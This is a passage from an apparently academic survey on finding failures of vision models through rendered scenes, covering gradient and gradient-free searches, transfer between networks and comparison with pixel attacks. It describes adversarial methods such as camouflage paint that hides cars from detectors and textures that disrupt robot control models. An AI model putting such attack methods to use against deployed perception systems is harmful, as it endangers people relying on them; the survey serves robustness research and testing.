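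Liu and colleagues' renderer is fast because it ignores changes in visibility. They argue that an infinitely small movement does not change which surface a pixel shows, which is true except along edges. This causes no error for lighting, because changing the light does not change which surfaces the camera sees, and their renderer has no shadows whose edges could move. The error is small for small dents, which mostly affect shading. It would be much larger for pose, because turning a bus moves its whole outline and brings a different side into view, and a gradient that covers only shading would miss most of this. Liu and colleagues did not search over pose, and list it as future work that would need derivatives of visibility. The slower renderer is therefore most useful for pose, the parameter that did the most damage in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

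This may also have shaped what researchers choose to attack. In *RenderBender*, Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 28 works on attacks that use differentiable rendering and related methods. Fifteen altered textures, seven geometry, five pose, two lighting and one the camera or other sensors. They attribute the preference for textures to the field's origins in attacks on flat images. Another likely reason is that repainting an object leaves all its edges in place.

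### Unrealistic shading

An exact gradient can still lead to an unhelpful scene, because it is computed from the rendered image and not the real object. If the renderer has no shadows, the search may arrive at lighting that would cast a heavy shadow in reality, and the network might then receive a quite different image of the real object.

*UniTexture* (2026) describes a precaution against this. It searches for textures that disrupt vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Before the search, it adjusts the lighting for each camera view and the material of each object until the rendered object matches the images that the robot's model receives. It then holds those settings constant and changes only the texture. According to the paper, the search may exploit defects in the renderer without this step. The adjustment removes only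 the mismatches that the available settings can express. For example, changing an object's shininess can't add reflections between objects if the shading formula leaves them out.

### Local optima

A gradient search can also stop at a scene that is harder than all its close neighbours, even though much harder scenes exist elsewhere in the allowed set. In other cases the gradient vanishes. *SpectralSplats* (2026) analyses this for tracking, where a program moves a rendered object until it lines up with the same object in a video. If the two do not overlap, a small movement usually won't make them overlap, so the pixel mismatch stays the same and there is no gradient towards the target. The remaining gradient comes from chance overlaps with the background and can move the object the wrong way.

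Searches for failures can run into the same difficulty. Suppose a detector would miss a bus if a lamp post covered its front wheel, but the post is currently far from the bus in the image. Moving the post slightly changes only background pixels, so the gradient contains no information about what would happen if the post covered the wheel.

Searches over many views have a related problem. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) designs a paint pattern to hide a car from detectors at any angle, distance and lighting. The usual method draws these conditions at random and averages the gradients. Lou and colleagues found that three earlier patterns made this way all failed to hide the car at similar angles, which they attribute to the car's geometry and its unpainted parts. They argue that gradients from the easy views dominate the early steps, and the pattern settles before it works on the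 hard ones.

Their remedy is to divide the conditions into bins and keep a running difficulty score for each, so that the program draws difficult bins more often. They show that this amounts to minimising

τ · log Σ exp(Lᵢ / τ),

where Lᵢ is the loss in bin i and τ controls how much the worst bins dominate. This quantity is never smaller than the largest loss, so reducing it also limits the worst case. The match is exact only if the difficulty scores equal the current losses. In practice the scores are averages over past steps, when the paint was different, so the sampling follows this objective only approximately.

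### Searching through Gaussian splats and simulators

Gaussian splats suit gradient search well. Each splat fades out from its centre, so moving it changes the surrounding pixels smoothly. Fitting splats to photographs also already requires gradients for all their properties.

Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) use these gradients in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* to attack Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. Their method, DAGGER, applies projected gradient descent to the properties of the splats, though in the experiments they changed only the colours of the splats that made up the target object. After 11 steps the detector labelled a car as a person with more than 70% confidence. They also made the detector label a stop sign as a television, a train and a bird.

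These are individual examples, and the paper gives no attack rate for the method. The search could recolour each splat on the car separately, so the results are closer to a pixel-space attack painted onto a surface than to a scene a driver might meet, such as a rotated bus.

Unlike real paint, an ordinary splat can change colour with the viewing direction, because the fitting process stores highlights and other lighting effects as part of its colour. Hull and colleagues used this in a second attack, which needs no gradients from the detector. They fitted splats to renders of a car that looked normal from most angles but had the texture of a road when seen from above. The detector YOLOv8 missed the car in 78 of the 80 overhead views.

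This freedom is a defect for anyone looking for failures that could occur in reality. Lou and colleagues noticed in earlier work that searching through ordinary splats produced different paint for different viewpoints, which no single coat of paint could match. Their later paper, *R-PGA*, gives each splat a surface colour that is the same from every viewpoint, along with its roughness, metallic quality and facing direction, and computes the lighting separately. The search changes only the surface colour. Computing the lighting separately also makes it possible to relight the car during the search, which ordinary splats do not allow.

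They separate material from lighting only for the car. When they tried it across the whole scene, the reconstruction collapsed because errors filled the outer parts, which few photographs covered. An image-translation network instead produces a background to match the new light.

Many recent searches use simulators that have no gradients at all. *UNDREAM* (2025) describes the choice that researchers have faced: realistic simulators such as CARLA offer weather and moving traffic but no gradients, while differentiable renderers offer gradients but only restricted scenes. The paper presents a framework meant to combine the two. *Beyond the Patch* (2026), which attacks robot control networks, makes do with a composite image:

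I = (1 − M) · I_sim + M · I_diff.

The simulator draws the scene, I_sim, and a differentiable renderer draws only the object under attack, I_diff. The mask M is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere, so gradients reach the object's texture without passing through the simulator. *Tex3D* (2026) separates the object from its background in a similar way and optimises one texture over several views at every moment of a robot's task.

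This arrangement works for textures. It would be less suitable for pose, because moving the object would also move the edge of the mask, where the value jumps from 0 to 1. The simulator's shadows and reflections would also not move with the object.

### Do the failures transfer?

A gradient search needs access to the weights of the network it attacks. If the resulting images also fool other networks, one search can help test several models, including ones whose weights are secret.

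Liu and colleagues took 5,000 failures that they had found on a ResNet and showed them to four other networks. The table gives the share that fooled each one:

| Change | AlexNet | SqueezeNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 81.2% | 78.6% | 65.0% | 43.5% |
| Shape | 70.3% | 71.1% | 58.9% | 40.1% |

The attack may not have caused all of these failures. Liu and colleagues chose starting scenes that the classifier they attacked would recognise, but older, less accurate networks such as AlexNet may have misclassified some of those scenes before they were altered.

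They also tested whether the failures transferred between viewpoints. For each object, they selected 500 views that the network classified correctly, ran the search on a few of them, and checked the result on unseen views. Lighting optimised for one view caused errors in 29.4% of unseen views, and lighting optimised for five views in 64.2%. For shape, the figures were 0.6% and 3.6%. A likely reason is that new lighting changes the shading of the whole object, from every side, while small dents form a pattern that looks different from another angle. As a car drives past an object, bad lighting would therefore cause errors for longer than dents would.

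Jain and colleagues measured transfer between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 in both directions. They report the accuracy of each network on all the altered images, including those that had failed to fool the attacked network, so their figures are not comparable with the success rates above:

| Attack | VGG-16, attacked | ResNet-50, same images | ResNet-50, attacked | VGG-16, same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
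| Iterative fast gradient sign | 52.9% | 62.1% | 46.8% | 50.9% |
| Gradient descent | 65.7% | 71.6% | 61.2% | 66.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 48.5% | 58.8% | 69.7% | 76.1% |

ResNet-50 was right on 99.7% of the unaltered renders, but its accuracy fell sharply on images made to attack VGG-16. In every row, the second network's accuracy was only 4 to 10 percentage points higher than that of the network under attack.

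The results for single classes suggest that the two networks share fewer failures than the averages imply. On the Carlini-Wagner images made for VGG-16, that network recognised no buses, while ResNet-50 recognised 85.8% of them. VGG-16 recognised 63.5% of the boats, and ResNet-50 only 8.5%. ResNet-50's accuracy on boats had already fallen to 17.4% when Jain and colleagues took the worst of five small random rotations. It seems to have had trouble with rotated boats in general, including those produced by the search against VGG-16. Much of this transfer may therefore come from poses that are unusual for any network trained on the same renders.

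Transfer can be much weaker when the second model is very different. Lou and colleagues optimised their paint against YOLO-v3 and tested it in CARLA on 4,320 images that covered six kinds of weather, four distances and viewpoints from all sides. YOLO-v3's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.53 to 0.02. Four other detectors had scores between 0.57 and 0.74, which fell below 0.06, and the score of a fifth, PVT, fell from 0.73 to 0.25. But the scores of DINO and GLIP, which the paper classes as vision foundation models, fell less, from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP.

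## How are failures found without gradients from the renderer?

A gradient search needs derivatives of both the renderer and the vision model, but often at least one of the two doesn't provide them. Hull and colleagues note that researchers often give up the renderer's gradients to get the features of a full simulator such as CARLA. Zeng and colleagues used Blender, a 3D graphics program, because it produced better images and their differentiable renderer couldn't move or turn an object.

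The vision model may be closed too. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that outsiders can usually only send inputs to a commercial system and read its outputs. If the system answers in words, a program must also convert them into a score, and that step has no derivative.

One workaround is to search for failures using a differentiable stand-in for the renderer, then render the resulting scenes with the original. *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) tried this on agents that answer questions about simulated buildings. The altered scenes still caused errors with the original renderer, but fewer than with the stand-in.

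Without gradients from the renderer, a search can treat the renderer and the vision model as a single black box that takes in scene parameters and returns a score. The compute required then depends mainly on the number of renders.

### Parameter sweeps

A sweep tries several values of each parameter in every combination. Ten values for each of six parameters require one million renders, and a seventh parameter raises this to ten million. Leclerc and colleagues needed about 15 seconds per image for scenes with complex backgrounds. At that speed, a million images would take one worker 174 days. Their system used many processors at once and produced around 100 images a second, which would cut the time to less than three hours.

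Even a million renders can miss a narrow failure if they test only ten values of each parameter. Ten evenly spaced angles around a full turn are 36 degrees apart, so a failure that spans only 5 degrees has about a one in seven chance of including one of them. Random sampling covers each parameter more finely, since 1,000 random scenes test 1,000 different angles. The number of random renders needed to find a failure depends only on how common failures are, not on the number of parameters. If one in 10,000 allowed scenes fails, about 30,000 random renders give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

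A sweep pairs every value of one parameter with every value of the others, which makes it easier to work out which parameter caused a failure.

### Separating causes with 3DB

3DB, a toolkit by Leclerc and colleagues, is built for this kind of analysis. The user supplies meshes and backgrounds and chooses "controls", the changes the vision model should tolerate. Some controls change the scene before rendering, such as its pose, camera, lighting, occlusion or texture. Others change the rendered image, for example by adding blur or noise. Users can add a control by writing a function that takes a scene and parameters and returns the changed scene.

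Leclerc and colleagues provide regular and random grid searches, and users can add other search methods. Blender is the default renderer, chosen as a compromise between realism, speed and ease of use, and users can replace it with a more accurate or a faster one.

3DB records the settings and the model's answer for every image. In its dashboard, the user can make a parameter one axis of a heat map, hold it at one value, or average over it. With background on one axis and zoom on the other, a dark cell in an otherwise bright row and column indicates a failure that occurs only when that background and zoom are combined. An example is the model's failure on the orange at twofold zoom in front of one mountain scene.

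Averaging accuracy over the other parameters shows the effect of a single one. Accuracy with a background called "gray pier" was a fifth of the accuracy with "factory yard". For a coffee mug tested against 408 backgrounds, accuracy was highest with skies, fields and mountains and lowest with indoor and city scenes, although mugs are usually indoors. Leclerc and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when the background contained more edges, which suggests that clutter was the problem. However, indoor scenes also differ from fields in lighting, so the correlation doesn't prove that clutter was the cause.

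A custom control can test a suspected cause of failure directly. 3DB can record which part of an object's surface appears at each pixel, and these records showed that accuracy on the mug was lower when its inside was visible. Mugs in the training photographs usually contained coffee, so Leclerc and colleagues wrote a control that filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee while keeping the viewpoint fixed. The classifier, a ResNet-18, gave the same answer for every liquid in only 20.7% of the views. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee.

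Nothing else in the scene changed, so the liquid must have caused the different predictions. But the classifier had recognised this mug in only 13.4% of simple renders on a white background. Its predictions may have been so uncertain that almost any change would have altered them.

### Finite differences

A program can estimate a gradient by changing one parameter slightly in each direction and comparing the losses. For parameter d, the central-difference formula is

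∂L/∂θ_d ≈ [L(θ + δe_d) − L(θ − δe_d)] / 2δ,

where e_d is a list with 1 in position d and 0 elsewhere, and δ is the size of the change. Each parameter needs two renders. Zeng and colleagues had 14 parameters (five for lighting and three each for rotation, position and colour), so one full gradient costs 28 renders.

The score for the matte patch under a lamp was 4 cos φ − 3. Rendering the patch at 19° and 21° gives scores of 0.782 and 0.734, so the estimated slope at 20° is −0.024 per degree, which matches the exact value to three decimal places.

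If δ is too large, the estimate misses curves in the loss, but if it is too small, noise dominates. Suppose random noise in the renderer can shift each score by up to 0.01. With δ at 1°, the estimated slope could be wrong by 0.01 per degree, which still leaves the correct sign. With δ at 0.1°, the error could reach 0.1 per degree, four times the true slope. Rounding causes a similar problem when the renderer stores colours as whole numbers, because a tiny change in the scene may not alter any pixel.

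Unlike the simpler differentiable renderers, finite differences capture how an object's moving outline affects the loss, as long as the change is large enough to move the outline across some pixels. The method therefore works for pose, although pixel size limits the precision of the estimate.

Zeng and colleagues searched for failures of AlexNet, an early image classifier, using up to 500 steps per starting image. Computing a full gradient at all 500 steps would take 14,000 renders per image, so their method can update a random subset of the parameters instead. They found failures for only 14 of 102 images on AlexNet and 6 on ResNet-34, and note that a stronger optimiser might find more.

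After a successful search, they tested which changes mattered by dividing the 14 parameters into four groups and applying each of the 16 possible combinations of changes. In one image, the effects of colour and rotation roughly added up. In another, rotation alone did little, but adding it to the colour change caused a drop of 26%, apparently in the network's confidence. This method takes at most 16 renders, far fewer than a sweep, but it explains only the failure that the search found.

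### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy changes all the parameters at once. It renders a group of random variations on a scene and uses their scores to decide where to look next. One version, natural evolution strategies, estimates a gradient from n variations:

∇L(θ) ≈ (1/nσ) · Σ L(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ.

Each εᵢ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the size of the changes. The estimate points more towards variations with a high loss. It takes n renders however many parameters there are, but it becomes noisier as the number of parameters grows. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses this method because it needs only outputs and still works when text is converted into a score.

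CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also adapts the directions it searches in. Madan and colleagues built CMA-Search on it. For the ten camera parameters, CMA-Search works as follows.

1. Sample a group of candidates from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix C. At first, μ is the starting scene and C gives every parameter the same spread.
2. Render and classify each candidate. If the network gets one wrong, stop and return it.
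3. Rank the candidates by the network's confidence in the correct label, lowest first.
4. Move μ towards the best candidates and reshape C to match the directions in which they lie. Then return to step 1, for up to 15 rounds.

Suppose that only two parameters vary, the camera's turn and its height, and that the first round has four candidates:

| Turn | Height | Confidence in the correct label |
|---|---|---|
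| +2 | +1 | 70% |
| +1 | −1 | 84% |
| −1 | +2 | 88% |
| −2 | −1 | 93% |

The best two candidates average to a turn of +1.5 and a height of 0, which becomes the new mean. Their average squared distance from the old mean is 2.5 for turn and 1 for height, so the next round explores turn more widely than height. The full algorithm also weights the candidates and combines the new covariance with the old one.

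The method needs few renders. Under a common default rule, the number of candidates per round is 4 plus 3 ln d rounded down, where d is the number of parameters. This gives ten candidates for ten parameters, or at most 150 renders in 15 rounds. *MAPS* (2026) uses CMA-ES for the opposite purpose, to find scenes in which classifiers recognise an object. A search can take 6,000 renders, with six candidates per round, up to 100 rounds and up to ten restarts, because a single run may get stuck in a local optimum. For all but five of 2,618 objects, at least one of the three classifiers eventually gave the right answer. Such a search could help with the first step of the full cycle, checking that the vision model recognises the object at all.

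Gradient-free search is attractive when the model is closed or complex. *Eva-VLA* (2025) uses CMA-ES to vary object pose and lighting in tests of robot control models, because CMA-ES requires neither a differentiable simulator nor access to the model's gradients.

Madan and colleagues had gradients because they rendered their objects with Redner, but they report that gradient descent struggled to find failures in their scenes. They attribute this to the small number of parameters. This may not be true in general, since Jain and colleagues' pose attacks worked with gradients from the same renderer. However, those attacks allowed much larger changes.

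### Searching within the training distribution

Madan and colleagues designed CMA-Search to test whether a network can fail on a scene close to one it gets right, even when the failing scene comes from the same range as its training data. They needed full control over that range, so they rendered their own images. They used 40 ShapeNet objects from each of 11 categories and rendered each object 1,000 times, for a total of 440,000 images, which they round to half a million. Every object had the same material and background, so that neither could give clues to the category.

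They drew the camera and lighting parameters at random from fixed ranges, mostly from uniform distributions. For example, the camera was between 0.5 and 8 units from the centre, and its field of view was between 35 and 100 degrees. Each scene had one to four lamps, with colours drawn evenly from all possible mixtures. The test images came from the same distributions, and the search had to stay within them. A failure therefore can't be due to a kind of view or lighting missing from the training set.

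The results for seven networks were as follows. The distances are averages, given as a percentage of the parameters' range.

| Network | Accuracy on training objects | Camera attack rate | Camera distance | Lighting attack rate | Lighting distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
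| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |

Madan and colleagues calculated the 1.83% from the camera parameters together, although they describe it as a change in camera position. For field of view, 1.83% of the range is about 1.2 degrees. The network was trained on many images on either side of such a small change.

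The last three networks are transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them. They had the highest attack rates but also the lowest accuracy. A network that often fails on random images is likely to have failures close to its successes, so the table doesn't show that transformers are inherently more fragile. The anti-aliased and shift-invariant networks, which are designed to give the same answer when a picture moves sideways, were the most accurate. Even so, the search turned about half of their correct answers into wrong ones by changing the camera.

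Rendering was slow, so each attack rate comes from ten repeats with 20 starting images each. If the 200 images are independent, the margin of error on the 71% attack rate is about six percentage points.

Madan and colleagues also plotted the camera parameters of misclassified images and found no clear pattern. Upside-down views, for example, were not noticeably worse. In 3DB, Leclerc and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on orientation, except for round objects such as tennis balls. The training data may explain the difference. Madan and colleagues trained their networks on all orientations equally, while Leclerc and colleagues tested a network trained on photographs, which mostly show objects from familiar angles. If so, training on evenly distributed views may remove large regions of camera parameters where a network does poorly but leave many small ones.

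CMA-Search can also start from a photograph. It varies only three numbers, which move the camera along three axes, and a separate network generates the new views. It found nearby views that ResNet-18 and CLIP misclassified, but Madan and colleagues can't be sure that these views belong to the distribution of the training photographs.

### The ground-truth boundary theory

Madan and colleagues compare two explanations for why a network fails so close to inputs it gets right, even on the kind of data it was trained on. The first is that the network has learned an overly irregular function, with small spikes of error scattered across its inputs. If so, better regularisation, meaning training that favours smoother functions, should help. The second, the ground-truth boundary theory, is that the function is smooth but its boundary is slightly misplaced, as with the abstract points. With many dimensions,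 most data lies near a true boundary between classes, so even a small error in the position of the learned boundary puts failures close to many correct answers.

With those points, training data rarely comes near the boundary. The class with coordinates between −10 and 10 is closest to the other class in the corner where all its coordinates are near 10. With 20 coordinates, the chance that a random point has all of them above 5 is (1/4)²⁰, or about one in a trillion. A training set of 100,000 points will almost certainly contain no such point, so the data does little to determine where the boundary passes through that corner. A search can still reach the corner in small steps, and CMA-Search could take up to 1,500 rounds for these points.

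The best evidence for the theory comes from plots of the area around each failure. Madan and colleagues started at a correctly classified point, moved in small steps towards the failure and in a random perpendicular direction, and recorded the network's answer at each step. The failures formed one continuous band between the correct answers and the edge of the class's range. Under the first explanation, they would have been scattered in separate spots. Adding training data also increased the average distance to the nearest failure the search found, as expected if more data moves the boundary towards its proper place.

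However, the amount of data isn't the whole explanation. A network that had become robust after training on 100,000 points with 20 coordinates was retrained in two ways. The average attack rate was 0.08 with newly drawn training points, but 0.99 with the original points and different random starting weights. This is compatible with a misplaced boundary, since the starting weights may determine where the boundary goes when the data does not. Two networks with the same training data and nearly perfect test accuracy can therefore differ enormously in robustness.

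The evidence is weaker for images of objects. Madan and colleagues could not repeat the plots because the boundaries between object categories are hard to define. They did find failures close to correctly classified images, but scattered spikes could also cause such failures.

### Learning to generate failing faces

CMA-Search starts from one correctly classified scene and searches nearby scenes. A learned sampler instead adjusts a probability distribution over scenes until it produces failures. In *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models*, Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues trained such a sampler to find synthetic faces that a recognition network cannot match.

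They used FLAME, a morphable head model based on 3,800 scans. For each set of parameters, they rendered the head from the front and from another angle. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of the two lists is its measure of how alike the faces are. If the similarity is below about 0.3, the network classifies the faces as different people. The correct answer is always "same person", because both images show the same digital head.

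The sampler is a normal distribution with a learned mean μ and a fixed variance σ² of 0.05. In each round, it draws K sets of parameters. If none causes a failure, it updates the mean with a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. For a normal distribution, the update is

μ ← μ + η · (1/K) · Σ (Rₖ − β) · (θₖ − μ) / σ²,

where η is the step size, Rₖ is the reward for scene θₖ and β is a baseline, such as the average reward. The reward should be higher when the network finds the two images less alike. The mean then moves towards faces that are harder than the baseline and away from easier ones. Natural evolution strategies use essentially the same calculation.

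In the larger test, Ruiz and colleagues varied 30 shape parameters, 30 texture parameters and two angles. They ran 100 searches of up to 200 rounds each against each of four networks. For comparison, they ran 100 searches with a simpler random optimiser and drew 1,000 faces at random.

| Network | Failures in random faces | Random optimiser: searches that succeeded | Learned sampler: searches that succeeded |
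|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 0.1% | 7% | 51% |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 0.1% | 14% | 43% |
| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 0.2% | 27% | 66% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0% | 4% | 42% |

The paper presents these results as a fall in accuracy, for example from 99.9% to 49% for the first network. But the 99.9% is for single faces, while the 49% is for whole searches, each of which had many chances to find a failure. The searches against that network found 51 failures in 12,587 rounds, or about 0.4% per round, compared with one failure in 1,000 random faces. The paper concludes that the learned sampler is four times as efficient. With only one random failure, the true failure rate for random faces could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.56%, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The advantage is also smaller if each round renders several faces. The comparison with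 the random optimiser is more convincing, because the learned sampler succeeded more often against all four networks.

Some of the failing faces may also be unrealistic. Ruiz and colleagues limited each shape and texture parameter to two standard deviations from the average, but a face could reach many of these limits at once. If real faces follow the model's normal distribution, a face at all 60 limits would be twice as far from the average as a typical face, and almost no real person would look like that. The failing faces often had asymmetries and exaggerated features, such as long noses.

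To check that a simulator can reveal a weakness caused by gaps in real training data, researchers trained one network without photographs of faces turned far to one side, and another without faces turned far to the other. On synthetic profiles facing the first network's missing direction, its similarity score was 0.18 lower than a normally trained network's, while the second network's was only 0.01 lower. On profiles facing the other way, the second network's score was 0.16 lower, but the first network's was also 0.10 lower. The simulator therefore detected both gaps, but only the first set of profiles clearly separated the network with the gap from the one without it.

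Ruiz and colleagues then tested whether failures are isolated points or parts of larger regions. Their program starts from a failing face and tests its neighbours on a grid, then the neighbours of every new failure, until it has mapped the connected region. When they varied one shape parameter and one texture parameter, only the first of the four networks had such a region. The method suits small numbers of parameters because each grid point has two neighbours per parameter, which makes four for two parameters and 124 for 62.

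### Why ViewFool searches for a distribution

A single failing viewpoint may matter little in practice. Nobody can place a real camera at exactly the computed position, and if the failure disappears one degree away, a moving camera will rarely encounter it. The failure could also come from a small defect in the object model.

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, therefore look for a distribution of viewpoints that mislead a vision model. They represent each object as a NeRF. According to Hull and colleagues, they fitted each one to 100 images of a digital object. *ViewFool* combines the search for failures with an entropy term, which rewards variety. If p is the distribution, v a viewpoint and H(p) the entropy, an objective of this kind is

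max over p of E[ L(F(R(v)), y) ] + λ · H(p), with v drawn from p.

If λ were zero, the best solution would put all the probability on the worst viewpoint, because an average loss can't exceed the highest loss. With a positive λ, the best solution also includes other difficult views. If p can take any shape, that solution gives each viewpoint a probability proportional to exp(L/λ). Suppose three viewpoints have losses of 3, 2.9 and 1, and λ is 0.5. The first is then only 1.2 times as likely as the second, but 55 times as likely as the third.

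A program can estimate the average loss and improve p from sampled renders alone, as in the face experiments. The resulting distribution also provides many different images for training. But a broad region of failures doesn't prove that the vision model is at fault, because fog in a reconstruction can also affect many neighbouring views.

The shape of the distribution limits what the search can find. If a chair is hard to recognise from above and from below but easy from the side, a distribution with one peak must either cover only one of the difficult regions or include the easy views between them. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises ViewFool for failing to discover diverse viewpoints. A related paper, *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), describes a successor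 called GMVFool, which learns a mixture of several normal distributions so that each can cover a different region.

Some methods still search for individual viewpoints. *LychSim* (2026), a simulation framework, moves a camera around an object to find views in which SAM, a model that outlines objects, does worst. The search minimises the overlap between SAM's outline and the exact outline, which the simulator provides.

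### Bayesian optimisation and searches guided by past results

When each render is slow, it can be worth using more computation to choose the next scene. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to all the results so far. The model predicts a score for any untested scene and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The program renders the scene that looks most promising, then refits the model with the new result included.

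Suppose the program has to choose between two untested camera angles, and a low score means the classifier is close to failing. The predicted score is 0.4 ± 0.05 for the first angle and 0.6 ± 0.4 for the second. A common rule is to subtract the uncertainty from the prediction and choose the lower result. This gives 0.35 and 0.2, so the program tries the second angle. Its predicted score is higher, but the prediction is so uncertain that the classifier could easily fail there.

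Bayesian search suits problems with few parameters. When there are many, it needs a lot of results before its predictions are useful, and refitting a Gaussian process becomes slow as the results accumulate. *AdvNav* (2026), which attacks agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings, uses Bayesian search only as a baseline and for a small task. The search chooses where to put a black patch of fixed size and colour that blocks part of the camera's view.

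*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) uses written instructions instead of numerical parameters to edit photographs. The instructions change the background, the weather or an object's material and colour, so the method can test changes that are hard to express as numbers. It records how each instruction affected the classifier and uses this history to guide later attempts, until it finds a failure or runs out of queries. A renderer with a fixed mesh keeps the object the same, but an image editor might not, so each misclassified image goes through a separate check for naturalness before it counts as a failure.

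## How do these failures compare with pixel-space adversarial attacks?

A pixel-space attack can change each colour value in an image separately, while a search over scene parameters can produce only images that the renderer can draw. Zeng and colleagues compared the two in 2017 by attacking the same networks on the same images. They measured both kinds of change as the typical colour change per pixel in the finished image.

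They trained AlexNet and ResNet-34 to recognise 55 classes of ShapeNet object. They then chose 233 test images that both networks classified correctly, favouring those on which ResNet-34 was most confident. Using a differentiable renderer, they attacked these images with up to 120 steps of the iterative fast gradient sign method, changing either the pixels or one of three physical factors: the directions the surface faces, the lighting and the material. A fifth attack could change all three factors together. The table gives the visible change in thousandths of the full colour range.

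| What the attack changed | AlexNet: success | AlexNet: visible change | ResNet-34: success | ResNet-34: visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.00% | 5.7 | 99.57% | 5.1 |
| Surface directions | 89.27% | 10.8 | 88.41% | 9.3 |
| Lighting | 29.61% | 25.8 | 14.16% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.88% | 25.8 | 3.43% | 55.2 |
| All three physical factors | 94.42% | 18.1 | 94.85% | 16.4 |

On ResNet-34, the combined physical attack succeeded almost as often as the pixel attack but needed about three times the visible change. Surface directions probably account for most of its success. Adding lighting and material fooled the network on only about 15 more images and nearly doubled the visible change. The 55.2 figure for material comes from only eight successful attacks.

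The attacks ranked in the same order on the CLEVR question-answering network. Pixel attacks succeeded in 96.33% of cases, while changing surface directions succeeded in 83.67%, lighting in 48.67%, material in 8.33%, and all three together in 90.67%. Some of the wrong answers didn't fit the question, such as "no" when the network was asked for an object's shape.

The gap was much wider in Blender, where the search had only 14 parameters and no gradients from the renderer. Pixel attacks succeeded on 99 of 102 images for AlexNet and on all 102 for ResNet-34. Physical attacks with the same number of steps succeeded on 14 for AlexNet and 6 for ResNet-34. On CLEVR scenes, 66 of 100 pixel attacks succeeded within 500 steps, but only 22 physical ones did.

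### Why pixels are easier to attack

Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to rendering, which makes pixels change together, so changes that help the attack come with others that hinder it.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives the image change that raises the loss fastest, and a pixel attack can follow it exactly. A search with d scene parameters can change an image of n colour values in only d independent ways, so it can follow only part of the gradient. If the overlap is no better than chance, the length of that part is about

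√(d/n)

of the whole. With 14 parameters and the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, this is about 1%, so the scene search would need a hundred times as much image change for the same small rise in loss. Real gradients aren't random, so the formula is only a guide.

It does help to explain why surface directions were so easy to attack. Zeng and colleagues stored the surface direction as two angles at every pixel, which gives 401,408 adjustable numbers for their 448 by 448 images, compared with 602,112 colour values. The same formula then gives up to 82%. Each angle also affects only a tiny part of the image, as a colour value does. The lighting in this experiment could have many adjustable numbers too, because it was a picture of the surroundings with a separate brightness for each direction. But each of those numbers changes the shading over a large part of the object.

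Using parameters therefore doesn't necessarily restrict an attack. "Physical" attacks can vary anywhere from three numbers, as in the skylight model that Liu and colleagues used, to several hundred thousand surface angles. Those with the most freedom behave much like pixel attacks.

They may also be less physical than the name implies. A real surface has one height at each point, and its slopes have to fit together. If a search adjusts the direction at every pixel separately, the result may not match any possible surface, so some of the 88.41% may be impossible objects. Moving the corner points of a mesh avoids this problem because the renderer then computes the directions from an actual surface.

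### Failures that a gradient search misses

The low success rates for lighting and material may also reflect a weak search. On ResNet-34, searches over these two factors almost never reached Zeng and colleagues' limit on pixel changes, so most could have changed the image more without exceeding it.

With fewer parameters, a program can check every combination and measure how much a gradient search misses. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) did this for rotations and shifts of flat images, which need no object model and reveal no new side of the object. The image could turn by up to 30 degrees either way and move by up to about 10% of its size in each direction. Using 31 angles and five shifts along each axis gave 775 combinations.

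The experiments tested standard classifiers on three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in many classes). The table gives each classifier's accuracy after the search.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
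| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| All 775 combinations | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient search made the classifier look fairly robust, although almost every image had a transformation that fooled it. Ten random guesses fooled the classifiers more often than 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search can get stuck, and on MNIST, large flat areas where it has no slope to follow. Earlier work had found that in pixel space, the peaks a search reaches tend to be about equally high, so it matters less which one it finds.

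Having few parameters makes a failure easier to describe but can make it harder to find with gradient-based search. This is consistent with the trouble Madan and colleagues had with gradient descent over camera parameters. The true gap between pixel and physical attacks may therefore be smaller than Zeng and colleagues' success rates suggest.

### Can a physical change reproduce a pixel attack?

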